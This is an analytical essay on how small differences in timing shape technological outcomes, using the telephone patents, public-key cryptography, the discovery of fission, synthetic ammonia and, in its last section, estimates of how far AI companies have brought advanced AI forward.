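The Navy's head start gave light-water reactors an advantage, but other designs could still have overcome it for several years. A head start at a patent office can take effect much faster, because the office grants the exclusive right to only one applicant, even if others were close behind. So even when a technology is almost certain to be invented, a few days can decide who owns it.

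### Bell and Gray at the Patent Office

On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell applied for a United States patent on an "improvement in telegraphy". Later that day, according to an 1888 U.S. Supreme Court ruling, the engineer Elisha Gray filed a caveat (a provisional notice of an unfinished invention) for sending speech along a wire. The Patent Office suspended Bell's application so that Gray could submit a full one, then lifted the suspension when it appeared that Bell's papers had arrived first. It issued Bell's patent on 7 March. Bell did not manage to speak a sentence to his assistant over a wire until three days later.

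The telephone itself hardly depended on Bell. Earlier devices for sending sound made and broke an electric circuit, which carried the pitch of a note but not speech. Bell realised that speech needed a continuous current that rose and fell with the sound, and Gray's caveat used the same principle. *Who Invented the Telephone?* (Beauchamp, 2010) also describes an instrument, built by the German scientist Philipp Reis in the early 1860s, that could transmit speech with slight adjustment and careful handling. If someone else would have built a working telephone within a year, and people use telephones for 150 years, the telephone's existence is less than 1 per cent contingent on Bell.

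Filing a few hours before Gray helped Bell get the telephone patent without a contest, and from then on others had to overturn it. The order of filing did not settle ownership, because under America's first-to-invent rule a rival who filed later could still win by proving earlier work. Opponents later alleged that Bell's lawyers had seen Gray's caveat and copied part of it into his application. The Supreme Court rejected the charge, while Beauchamp considers the evidence circumstantial but suggestive.

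### How much the patent covered

Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, entered the telephone business in 1878 with patents from Gray, Thomas Edison and the physicist Amos Dolbear, and soon overtook Bell's licensees in New York and Chicago. Bell's company sued, and the two sides settled in late 1879. The settlement left telegraphs to Western Union and telephones to Bell's investors (*Telephomania*, 2014). Bell's company received exclusive rights to Western Union's telephone patents and gave it a minority stake in return. According to Beauchamp, Western Union left the telephone business to deal with threats to its telegraph business. So if Gray had won the patent, Western Union would probably have owned the telephone, and Americans would still have had a telephone monopoly.

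How much Bell's company owned depended on how the courts described his invention. Bell wanted his lawyer, Chauncey Smith, to stress the parts of the patent about the continuous current. Smith relied instead on its fifth claim, which covered the method of transmitting "vocal or other sounds". In 1881 a judge in Boston ruled that Bell had discovered "a new art" and that his rights were not confined to any particular machinery. By then telephones needed the much better transmitters that Edison, Emile Berliner and others had developed, and the ruling put those under Bell's control too. Courts in other countries read his claims more narrowly. If American judges had described the invention as one particular instrument, rivals could have sold their own telephones.

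According to the Telecommunications History Group's *The Telephone Patent Follies*, Berliner filed a caveat for a telephone transmitter two weeks before Edison applied for his patent in April 1877, and Bell's company bought Berliner's invention.

Bell's company brought some 600 suits against other firms. Its most serious opponents backed Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic who said he had built telephones in the 1860s. In 1882 the two sides tested copies of his early instruments for three days, and the copies transmitted only an occasional word. Later copies did transmit speech, but he had built them differently. Most of the Supreme Court also did not believe that a man with a working telephone would have spent years promoting a clock and a tap instead. Yet three of the seven justices who decided the case in 1888 thought the evidence for Drawbaugh was overwhelming. If one more had agreed,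 the monopoly would probably have ended about five years before the patents expired.

### After the patents expired

Bell's two main patents expired in March 1893 and January 1894, according to Mises Wire. Independent telephone companies then spread quickly, first in places Bell's company had neglected. The figures below come from Richard Gabel's *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920*.

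| | Patent monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in Bell telephones | 6.3 per cent (1885–94) | 21.5 per cent (1895–1906) |
| Bell's average revenue per telephone | 88 dollars (1895, just after expiry) | 43 dollars (1907) |
| Bell's return on investment | Nearly 46 per cent | About 8 per cent (1900–06) |
| Bell's share of American telephones | All | 51 per cent (1907) |

Rates fell about as much in towns where Bell had no competitor as in towns where it had one. Theodore Vail, who became president of Bell's parent company, AT&T, in 1907, took this to show that the company's own savings had lowered prices. Richard Gabel replies that there is no evidence of comparable savings under the monopoly. The threat of a new competitor may also have kept prices down in towns that did not yet have one.

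Bell therefore had exclusive control for about fourteen years from the 1879 settlement, and thirteen years after that its share had fallen to half. But bankers who gained control of the company in 1907 put Vail in charge, and he began buying up the independents. Bell's share rose to 59 per cent by 1912. Faced with antitrust complaints, the company promised in 1913 to stop acquiring competitors and to connect its lines to theirs. Congress allowed such acquisitions again in 1921, and by the end of 1968 Bell had about 84 per cent of American telephones.

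Historians disagree about how much of this was due to the patents. Beauchamp argues that the monopoly gave the company the market position, technical lead and capital that its later dominance rested on. Vail apparently intended this, since according to *History of Computer Communications*, the company's strategy when he first joined it in 1878 was to use the patent years to build a business strong enough to survive the patents' expiry. The economist David Gabel, in *Competition in a Network Industry*, attributes the recovery to AT&T's predatory response to new companies, which worked because of government regulation and imperfect capital markets.

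The telephones that Bell's company installed under the patents explain little of its dominance, since they were less than a twentieth of the number in use in 1907. Its long-distance lines explain more. The company had pioneered these lines and refused to let many independents use them, so those firms' customers could call only within a limited area. When the independents tried to build their own long-distance network in 1899, their main financial backer withdrew at the request of the banker J. P. Morgan. Richard Gabel thinks the industry would have been more evenly divided if all the companies had connected their lines from the start, but both Bell and the independents opposed this and legislators did not require it.

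The patents therefore seem to have determined which company was best placed to dominate, but whether any company would dominate depended more on later decisions about connection, finance and mergers. The legal monopoly was highly contingent on Bell's patent but not very persistent. The dominance that followed was more persistent, though it was less clearly contingent on the patent.

### Races with a single winner

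When only the first inventor gets the reward, competition between firms can also bring an invention forward too early, as Barzel (1968) argued in *Optimal timing of innovations*. Suppose an invention costs 100 million to develop at any date, its yearly benefit grows by 3 per cent a year, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Waiting a year saves 10 million in interest but loses a year's benefit, so it is best to wait until the benefit reaches 10 million a year. A firm that was sure of owning the invention would do so.

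Rivals can't afford to wait that long. If one firm plans to develop the invention when the benefit reaches 10 million, another can do so slightly earlier and still make a profit, and a third can move before that. This continues until there is no profit left to compete for. With interest at *r*, growth at *g* and a cost of *K*, the two dates are those at which the yearly benefit reaches:

- best date: *rK* = 0.10 × 100 million = 10 million
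- date with rivalry: (*r* − *g*)*K* = 0.07 × 100 million = 7 million

The benefit takes about 12 years to grow from 7 million to 10 million, so rivalry brings the invention forward by about 12 years. People get to use it sooner, but the extra cost of paying for it so early uses up all its value.

This calculation assumes that the winner keeps the whole benefit permanently. If the winner can keep only 70 per cent, the firms will wait until the benefit is 10 million, which happens to be the best date. If the winner keeps less, they will develop the invention too late. Whether a race makes a technology arrive too soon therefore depends on how much control the winner gets and how long it lasts.

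In Barzel's problem, the date is the same whichever of several equal firms wins. In later models of patent races, firms respond to each other's spending and progress. Reinganum (1989) surveyed many of these models in *The Timing of Innovation*. The value of a small lead depends partly on how predictable research is. Suppose one of two laboratories expects to finish a year before the other, and their errors in predicting their finishing dates are independent and follow a bell curve.

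| Typical error in each laboratory's date | Chance that the leader finishes first |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Over 99 per cent |
| 1 year | 76 per cent |
| 4 years | 57 per cent |

If competing laboratories can see each other's progress, the one behind may give up rather than keep paying for research in a race it expects to lose. A small lead can then decide the race well before anybody finishes, and the leader can slow down because it is no longer under pressure. But if research advances by unpredictable leaps, the laboratory behind still has a reason to continue.

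These models apply only if the winner can keep others out. Otherwise, it may be better to come second. In a model by the economists Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, one firm can enter a market early with a poor product while the other keeps developing its own, and the later firm makes more money with a better one. A small lead therefore decides control only if the leader has an exclusive right or a secret. An exclusive right expires, and rivals may find ways around it, though a patent does cover devices that others invent independently. A secret has no expiry date, but anyone who discovers it independently is free to use or publish it.

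### Public-key cryptography

*Non-secret encryption* explains that until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand, and getting keys safely to everyone was a major problem. Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret key. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered its main ideas before academic researchers published them, but the agency kept the discovery secret.

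| Discovery | In secret at GCHQ | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption is possible without a shared secret key | James Ellis, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 |
| A practical method that relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number | Clifford Cocks, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 |
| Two people can agree on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

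An example with small numbers shows how the last of these works. Alice and Bob openly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. Alice secretly chooses 6, raises 3 to the power 6, divides by 17 and sends Bob the remainder, 15. Bob secretly chooses 7, does the same and sends her 11. Alice then raises 11 to the power 6, Bob raises 15 to the power 7, and each divides by 17. Both get the remainder 8, which they can use as their key. An eavesdropper has seen 3, 17, 15 and 11 but neither of the secret numbers. She could find them here by trying every possibility, but nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to find them when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

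*The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier on Security) reports that experts believe GCHQ's account, and *Going to war over prime numbers* (Times Higher Education) reports that Diffie accepts that the discoveries were parallel. GCHQ was two to six years ahead, a far longer lead than Bell had over Gray. But that lead gave GCHQ control only until Diffie and Hellman published in 1976, after which it could no longer withhold the basic idea.

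GCHQ had also made little use of its lead. It kept the work classified until 1997 and was reportedly unsure whether the method was foolproof, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*. Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) recounts that Ellis once told Diffie, "you people made much more of it than we did". Strangers could adopt public-key methods as a common standard only once the methods were published. Those methods now underlie most of the security protocols in regular use on the internet, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

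Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published their method, but an American patent covered it until 2000. If GCHQ had published Cocks's report in 1973, it would have been very hard for anyone to patent essentially the same method four years later. GCHQ's secrecy therefore helped other people gain control of the method in the United States.

A delay of twenty years in publishing public-key methods could have changed who was able to read private messages, though this is conjecture. If Diffie and Hellman had published in 1981 instead of 1976, probably few people would have noticed, because hardly anyone was buying things over computer networks. By the mid-1990s companies wanted to sell to strangers online. Without public-key methods, they might have relied on central offices that shared a secret key with each customer and issued a new key for each conversation. Whoever ran such an office could have read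 the messages, and so could any government able to compel its help. Once banks and software companies had built their systems around these offices, replacing them would have been expensive, even after somebody published a better method.

The likelihood of such a delay depends on how hard the method was for outsiders to discover. If there had been a 20 per cent chance each year that someone would rediscover and publish Cocks's method, the chance of it staying secret from 1973 to 1995 would have been less than 1 per cent. With a yearly chance of 5 per cent, it would have been about 32 per cent. Rediscovery after only four years fits the 20 per cent rate better, but a single case can't rule out the 5 per cent rate.

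## When a shift of a few years changes the outcome

A window is a limited period in which several lasting outcomes are still possible. Whether a shift of a few years changes the outcome depends on when the window falls and whether the window would have shifted too. A twenty-year delay to public-key cryptography might have mattered far more than a five-year one, because online trade would have begun in the meantime and the window might have closed before the method appeared.

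### Critical junctures

The political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define a critical juncture as a relatively short window in which people's choices are much likelier than usual to affect the outcome in question. "Short" means short compared with the effects that follow, so a decade can be a critical juncture for a result observed a century later but not for one observed the next year. Choices must also be likelier to affect the outcome during the window than either before or after it. In ordinary times, existing institutions and economic conditions leave even powerful people few real options. During a critical juncture those constraints loosen, and the choices people make then begin to constrain what they can do later.

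The same years can be critical for one outcome and ordinary for another. When power companies were settling on light-water reactors, the type of reactor was still open, but there was little chance of changing whether nuclear electricity would exist. For Capoccia and Kelemen, a period in which people seriously considered an alternative and narrowly rejected it is also a critical juncture, even though nothing changed. Historians who study only cases that ended in change may therefore misjudge what caused it. Capoccia and Kelemen exclude causes that build up steadily until they pass a threshold. The result may be sudden, but its probability has been rising all along, and no short period gave anyone a special chance to affect it.

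Capoccia and Kelemen's account differs from Arthur's model of competing technologies in who chooses. Arthur imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers gradually settle on one side of the road through chance events, such as dogs running out in front of them. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that governments often settled the matter. Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe. When a few people decide, the result can depend on who happens to be in office when a technology arrives.

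Capoccia and Kelemen suggest a score for how critical a juncture was:

criticalness = [(*P*₁ − *P*₀) / (1 − ln *P*₁)] × ln(*T*₁ / *T*₀)

*P*₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and *P*₁ is its probability afterwards. *T*₀ is the length of the juncture, and *T*₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. The part in square brackets measures what they call the probability jump, which is largest when the juncture made an unlikely outcome nearly certain. The ratio *T*₁ / *T*₀ is the temporal leverage, and the logarithm keeps events from scoring highly merely because they happened long ago.

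Capoccia and Kelemen's main example is Germany in January 1933, as described in the historian Henry Ashby Turner's *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power*. Turner thought that democracy was already beyond rescue that month, but that a military regime was still possible instead of a Nazi one. He counted hardly more than a dozen people whose decisions settled the matter, and he concluded from the documents that they were free to decide otherwise. The juncture lasted one month and the Nazi regime twelve years, so the temporal leverage is 144, with a natural logarithm of about 5. If the probability of a consolidated Nazi regime rose from 0.1 to 0.6, the score is 0.33 × 5, or about 1.6. If the same rise had taken six years, the score would have been about 0.2. Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect historians to calculate such scores, since nobody can assign precise probabilities to the past. They offer the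 formula to clarify what rival accounts disagree about.

Another of their examples comes close to the distinction between timing and outcome, since it shows how an indispensable step can be contingent only in its timing. The Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958, allowed national courts to ask the European Court of Justice how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official had suggested the provision, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. It brought the Court a steady flow of cases, and the Court used them to build up its authority. In 1963 and 1964 the Court ruled that individuals could rely on European law directly and that it took precedence over national law. The rulings were indispensable to what followed, yet Capoccia and Kelemen doubt that they amounted to a critical juncture. The Court always had a motive to make them and never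 lacked suitable cases, so it might well have made them later.

### Why the order of events matters

The score describes a period that has already ended. To find out what a technology would have done had it arrived earlier or later, one also has to know how the order of events affects their results.

Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) illustrates the point with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The proportion of red balls settles at a value that nobody can predict in advance. Suppose someone could choose the colour of one draw. Making the first draw red instead of black raises the expected final share of red from one third to two thirds. Doing the same at the hundredth draw raises it by about one percentage point.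 Pierson concludes that an event that comes "too late" may have no effect, though it would have had a large one earlier.

He thinks politics is especially prone to this. Legislators often make rules hard to change because they expect their rivals to win office. Reversing an old decision also hurts a politician right away, while the benefit may come under a successor. But a government can sometimes move everyone to a new standard together, as Britain did when it adopted metric units, so a missed opportunity can return when the main obstacle is coordination.

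An event can also come too early. In *The Study of Policy Development* (2005), Pierson takes an example from the sociologist Doug McAdam's history of the American civil rights movement. McAdam gives less weight to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools and the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56 than to the decline of the cotton economy after 1925. That decline weakened the movement's opponents and led many black Americans to migrate. Black churches, colleges and southern branches of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People then grew greatly. A boycott in 1930 would have had far less organisation behind it. These slow changes determined when such an event could succeed, and organisers could not have sped them up much.

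Pierson argues in *Not Just What, but When* (2000) that social scientists should study processes over time rather than at single moments, because the same event can have different effects at different points in a sequence. For a technology, the question is then what could make it arrive earlier or later in the sequence.

### Events that keep their own schedule

Shifting the date of a technology changes the outcome only if something else that affects the outcome does not shift with it. If the technology, its rivals, its uses and the political events around it all came two years earlier, as in one of Ord's advancements, they would still occur in the same order and produce the same result two years sooner.

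In the seawater example, the timing of the drought doesn't depend on research funding. The same is true of a politician's death, the expiry of an unrelated patent or a war with other causes. By contrast, rival laboratories often speed up when they hear of someone else's progress, and laws about a technology usually follow its appearance. Many events are only partly independent of the technology. An election takes place on a fixed date, for example, but a new technology may change who wins it.

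Capoccia and Kelemen accept that unrelated events can coincide and influence how a critical juncture ends, but they add that which events count as unrelated depends on one's theory. So anyone who claims that a window would still have occurred when it did has to explain what determined its timing.

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how likely a shift is to matter. Suppose that one independent event will settle a question for good, that it is equally likely to happen at any time in a span of *W* years, and that nobody knows the date in advance. A choice brings a technology forward by *d* years, with both the old and the new date inside the span. The order of the event and the technology changes only if the event falls between those two dates, so the probability is *d*/*W*. For a two-year shift, the probability is 4 per cent if the span is fifty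 years and 40 per cent if it is five.

*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* treats a probability as a share of possible cases. Read that way, *d*/*W* is the share of the event's possible dates that fall in the gap. A change of order may still make no difference, so *d*/*W* has to be multiplied by the chance that the order matters, which is one half in the table.

| Shift in the technology | Span of possible dates | Shift in the event | Chance that the order changes | Chance that the outcome changes |
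|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50 years | None | 4 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 2 years | 5 years | None | 40 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 2 years | 5 years | 1 year | 20 per cent | 10 per cent |
| 2 years | 5 years | 2 years | 0 | 0 |

In the lower rows, the event responds to the technology, so only the part of the shift that the event doesn't share can change which comes first.

Even a small chance of changing the outcome can matter more than the shift itself. Suppose a technology is worth 10 million a year, so getting it two years sooner is worth 20 million, but a change of order would lock in a worse arrangement that costs 1 million a year for 200 years. With a span of fifty years, the chance of a change of order is 2 per cent and the expected loss is 4 million, well below the gain. With a span of five years, the chance is 20 per cent and the expected loss is 40 million, twice the gain.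 A change of order could as easily lock in a better arrangement, and often nobody can tell beforehand which it would be.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that every date is equally likely. Wars and financial crises tend to follow warning signs, which narrow the range of likely dates. There may also be several turning events. If there are five independent ones, each with a 4 per cent chance of changing places with the technology, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent.

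Suppose that in 1940 the minister knew only that the drought would come at some time in the next forty years. Bringing the seawater machine forward from 1950 to 1945 then had a one in eight chance of getting it to the town before the wells ran dry instead of after. We now know that the drought came in 1947, so the machine arrived in time only because of the grant. The one in eight chance is the fairer measure of the minister's judgement, but the grant's effect depends on the actual dates.

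### Missed chances to discover fission

Nuclear fission is a demanding test, because scientists discovered it less than nine months before the Second World War began and could have discovered it years earlier. In fission, a heavy nucleus splits into two smaller ones. The physicist Enrico Fermi was probably the first to cause it, in his Rome laboratory in 1934, but he didn't realise he had done so.

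Fermi's group was firing neutrons at one element after another. Usually the nucleus absorbed a neutron and turned into the element one place higher in the periodic table. Uranium, element 92, was the heaviest known, so Fermi hoped to make element 93. Pearson (2015) recounts in *On the belated discovery of fission* that Fermi expected one or two patterns of radioactive decay and found more than four. Chemical tests showed that one of the new substances was not any of the elements from 86 to 92, so he concluded that it must be heavier than uranium. He didn't test for much lighter elements, because physicists believed that a neutron could knock nothing larger than an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons, out of a nucleus.

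The German chemist Ida Noddack objected almost at once. She wrote in 1934 that Fermi had not ruled out that "the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments" (quoted in Physics Today's *Ida Noddack*, 2016). Fermi knew of her suggestion and did nothing about it. Inference's *On the Discovery of Fission* points out that she had helped to discover rhenium, so other scientists had reason to take her seriously. But she and her husband had also wrongly claimed to have found element 43, and few physicists read the chemistry journal that published her paper. Her suggestion also conflicted with the accepted theory of nuclear reactions, which implied that uranium was 10⁴⁵³ times less likely to split in half than to emit an alpha particle.

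Other chances to discover fission followed. When Fermi looked for alpha particles from uranium, he wrapped it in aluminium foil to block its natural radiation, and the foil also stopped the fragments that would have revealed fission. According to Pearson, other groups apparently did see the large electrical pulses that the fragments cause, but blamed faulty equipment. The Swiss physicist Paul Scherrer, who was using thorium, thought that his Geiger counter had broken, according to a recollection on the Nuclear Museum's website. In Berlin in 1936, Fritz Strassmann reported finding barium, element 56, in uranium that he had exposed to neutrons, and his colleague Lise Meitner told him to throw the result away. In July 1938 Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić in Paris found a product that behaved like lanthanum, element 57, but they didn't believe that it was lanthanum, although it was.

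In December 1938 Strassmann and Otto Hahn proved that one of their products was barium. Meitner, by then a refugee in Sweden, worked out an explanation with her nephew Otto Frisch, who confirmed it with a simple experiment in January 1939. Pearson says the experiment would have been no harder in 1935. Two members of Fermi's group, Emilio Segrè and Edoardo Amaldi, each suggested that fission could have been discovered by 1935.

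The chances to discover fission were not independent, because nearly everyone believed that a nucleus could not split. If there had been six independent chances, each with a 20 per cent probability of success, the probability of missing them all would have been about 26 per cent, and the late discovery would have been moderately unlucky. Because the belief was shared, one persuasive person in 1934 might have turned several failures into successes, and without such a person a run of failures is much less surprising. The discovery was therefore close to certain within a decade or so of Fermi's experiments, but it could easily have come several years earlier and perhaps a year or two later.

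### What an earlier or later discovery would have met

Several events that affected the development of the bomb had causes unrelated to the discovery of fission. German universities began dismissing Jewish scientists in April 1933, according to Atomic Archive's chronology. Italy's race laws drove out Fermi, whose wife was Jewish, and he reached New York about three weeks before the news of fission, according to Physics Today (1976). The war in Europe also had separate causes. If fission had been discovered at a different time, the scientists available in each country would have been different.

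| | Early 1935 | December 1938 (actual) | December 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | In Rome | Leaving for New York | In New York |
| Meitner | In Berlin | In Sweden | In Sweden |
| Time until war in Europe | Over four years | Under nine months | War under way |
| The news | Published | Published | Possibly secret |

The recollection on the Nuclear Museum's site concludes that if physicists had discovered fission in 1933, German and Soviet work would have been well advanced by 1939, and the United States would probably not have had the first bomb. That date is rather early, since Fermi began his uranium experiments only in 1934, but the argument would be much the same for 1935. Pearson is more cautious. He thinks the war would almost certainly have taken a different form if the discovery had come even two years earlier, and might have turned nuclear sooner. But fear of nuclear weapons might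 have prevented the war, allowing the Nazi regime to survive, or started it earlier, as each side tried to destroy the other's installations.

These possibilities also show a limit of the *d*/*W* calculation, which treats the turning event as independent, whereas in Pearson's scenarios the discovery changes the date of the war. The date of the bomb also depended on the war. After Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt in August 1939, he set up a Uranium Committee, but according to the Nuclear Museum it was poorly funded, and many American scientists doubted that a weapon was feasible. This fits the view of the historian Alex Wellerstein, in *If Einstein Had Never Been Born, Would We Still Have Nuclear Weapons?*, that Einstein mattered less to the bomb than people suppose. The American effort became large only after British scientists reported in 1941 that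 a bomb was possible and the United States entered the war. It then took about three years and 2 billion dollars, and employed more than 100,000 workers at its peak.

If physicists had discovered fission in 1935, they would probably have understood much of the science by 1939. But few governments would have paid for the expensive factories needed to build a bomb without a war or the clear threat of one, so the earlier discovery might have brought the bomb forward by only two or three years.

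An earlier discovery of fission could still have changed who had the bomb first. The German army took charge of fission research in 1939. Early in 1942 it concluded that a weapon would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it handed most of the work back to civilian scientists. The historian Mark Walker has argued that German and American research had been at roughly the same stage until the previous winter. With several more years of research, German scientists might have given the army a more hopeful answer in 1942. They would still have had to build enormous plants under Allied bombing, with fewer resources than the United States. An earlier discovery would therefore have made a German bomb more likely, but it is hard to say whether it would have made one probable. It would also have given Britain and the Soviet Union more time to prepare.

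A later discovery of fission is less often discussed, but the case that it would have mattered seems at least as good. Scientists in several countries learned of fission at almost the same time because they were still publishing freely. In the spring of 1939, Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published evidence that fission releases extra neutrons, which made a chain reaction plausible, although Szilard had asked them to keep it secret. Within days, two German chemists wrote to their army about nuclear explosives. By 1940, American physicists had agreed to hold back such papers. If Hahn and Strassmann had made their discovery about nine months later, in wartime, Germany might have kept it secret, and the British study that persuaded the Americans might not have begun when it did.

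The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, about ten weeks after Germany surrendered and a month before Japan did. The Americans might have used the bomb in Europe if it had been ready a few months earlier, and might not have used it at all if it had come six months later. In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that Japan would have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs. Historians have disputed this ever since, but few think the war would have lasted long into 1946. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki therefore depended much more on timing than the existence of nuclear weapons did, and so did whatever those attacks taught later governments about using them.

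### The American monopoly

A small difference in date can decide which country gets a technology first without giving that country lasting control of it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it had just won a world war, but the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

Some people had expected the American lead in atomic weapons to be short. Gizmodo's *The report that could have made our world an alternate timeline* describes how a group of scientists under the physicist James Franck warned the American government of a coming arms race before the first bomb fell. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the bomb project for the government, thought a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expected the Soviet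 Union to need as long as twenty.

The American lead was short partly because Hiroshima revealed the most important secret, that a bomb could be made at all. Soviet spies, among them the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was a close copy. Stalin had started a small project during the war, and he gave it the highest priority within weeks of Hiroshima. So the Soviet schedule depended on the American one. If the American bomb had come two years later, the Soviet one would probably have come later too, and the American monopoly might have lasted about as long.

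The United States got little lasting advantage from its monopoly on the atomic bomb. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. During the monopoly, communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The bomb may have discouraged Soviet leaders from going further, but that is hard to establish, and it did not make them give up their own bomb project. A few public figures wanted to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, but the American government never adopted the idea, and its plan for international control of atomic energy failed.

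On Capoccia and Kelemen's account, the years from 1945 to 1949 could still have been a critical juncture, because people discussed alternatives and a government more willing to use force might have tried to make the American nuclear monopoly permanent. This single case, in which a democracy held the monopoly while demobilising its army, is good evidence that a four-year lead doesn't turn into lasting control by itself, but much weaker evidence about what Hitler's Germany would have done with the same lead.

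Nuclear weapons also show that a legal cutoff date can depend on when countries develop a technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had done so a little over two years earlier. If it had first tested in the middle of 1967, the negotiators might well have chosen a later date, because they already knew which countries had the bomb when they set the cutoff. India's first test, in 1974, came too late for such an adjustment because the treaty was already in force, and the treaty has never recognised India as a nuclear-weapon state.

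### Synthetic ammonia and the First World War

Germany's first factory for synthetic ammonia, built by the chemical company BASF at Oppau, began production in September 1913, eleven months before the First World War. Ammonia supplies nitrogen for fertiliser and for the nitric acid needed to make explosives. Before the war, Germany imported much of its nitrogen from Chile as natural nitrate. The chemist Fritz Haber had shown in 1909 how to make ammonia by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen under high pressure, and Carl Bosch of BASF had developed the process for industry.

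The British blockade soon cut off the nitrate from Chile. BASF learned to turn ammonia into nitrate on a large scale in 1915 and opened a much larger plant at Leuna in 1917. Without the Haber-Bosch process, Germany could plausibly have run out of explosives within a year or two, as is often claimed, but this is not certain because it had other sources of fixed nitrogen. Coke ovens gave off ammonia as a by-product, and the older cyanamide process, which fixes nitrogen with calcium carbide, supplied much more once the government paid for new plants. Without Haber and Bosch, the government would have built more of these plants, using electricity and labour that it also needed elsewhere.

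The war began for reasons that had nothing to do with ammonia, so a different opening date for Oppau would not have changed when it started. If the plant had been due to open two years later, in September 1915, it would have missed the start of the war. The army would then have wanted the process badly and might have hurried it, but BASF would have had to solve the remaining problems with many of its workers at the front. If Oppau had opened two years earlier, it would still have come before the war, and Germany would have entered the war with more ammonia. For someone in 1905 who thought that a European war was equally likely at any time in the next twenty years, a two-year shift in either direction had a 10 per cent chance of changing the order of events, although with the actual dates only a delay could have done so.

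Even then, the effects of the delay are conjecture. Germany lost the war even with synthetic ammonia, and might have lost it sooner without it. A peace in 1916 would have saved millions of lives and might have prevented the Russian Revolution, or led to a different one.

A two-year delay to BASF's ammonia process might have changed the course of the First World War, but it would probably have made little lasting difference to how the world makes ammonia or who controls it. Georges Claude in France and Luigi Casale in Italy developed their own high-pressure methods, and after the war the French government bought the right to use BASF's. By the late 1920s several countries were making synthetic ammonia, mostly for fertiliser.

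## How far AI companies have moved the date of advanced AI

Historians know when the First World War began and when BASF's ammonia plant opened, so they can at least ask what a two-year delay would have meant. Advanced AI, meaning systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do, has by most accounts not arrived yet. Estimating how far a company has brought it forward requires comparing the date it will arrive with the date it would have arrived without that company, and nobody knows either date.

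The gap between those dates is the company's acceleration effect, or how much sooner the technology arrives because of the company's existence or actions. If its engineers would otherwise have done much the same work for a rival, the effect is small, however much they achieved.

### How a company can bring AI forward

An AI company can speed up research by attracting money that would otherwise have been invested outside the field, in property for example, and spending it on chips and salaries. If the investors would otherwise have backed another AI company, the field's total funding does not change.

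The same is largely true of talent. In *Technocalvinism* (2025), Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, writes that Meta reportedly offered a single researcher more than a billion dollars, which suggests that the most skilled people are very scarce. Hiring one of them from a rival mostly moves their work to another company. Persuading physics students to take up AI adds to the total number of researchers, but only once the students have learned the field.

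Published methods help everyone who reads them. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Drago thinks publishing it was not Google's most profitable option.

A product release shows outsiders what the technology can already do. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. A release also pressures competitors, who may spend more or release their own products sooner.

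These channels reinforce one another, since a popular product attracts money, which pays for staff and chips. Adding up separate estimates for each channel would therefore count some of the gain twice.

### From an early product to early AI

In 2023 a commenter on an online forum guessed that the existence of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months. The commenter attributed most of this to OpenAI releasing ChatGPT, and then GPT-4 in March 2023, earlier than it would have without a rival. The commenter thought no other company was close to these two, so OpenAI could otherwise have taken its time.

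The comment appeared under a "playbook" for reducing the risks of AI by Holden Karnofsky, who then worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president. Karnofsky replied that it was a big leap to assume that releasing a product some months early brings advanced AI forward by the same number of months. He argued that research would have continued if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, and that the companies already in the field had enough money to work at close to full speed. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out, he said, and image generators were also attracting investors.

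As a rough calculation, suppose that ChatGPT set off a boom that made AI research 20 per cent faster, and that GPT-4 would otherwise have set off the same boom three and a half months later. Without ChatGPT, the field would then have lost about three weeks of progress, a fifth of the delay. The loss would equal the whole delay only if the boom had doubled the speed of research.

The size of the boom, and whether it would have been as large if it had come later, depend on what investors respond to. If money and recruits take a certain time to arrive after people first take notice, an early release brings them sooner. If investment follows the abilities of the best system the public has seen, ChatGPT's release date hardly mattered once GPT-4 was out. Karnofsky guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

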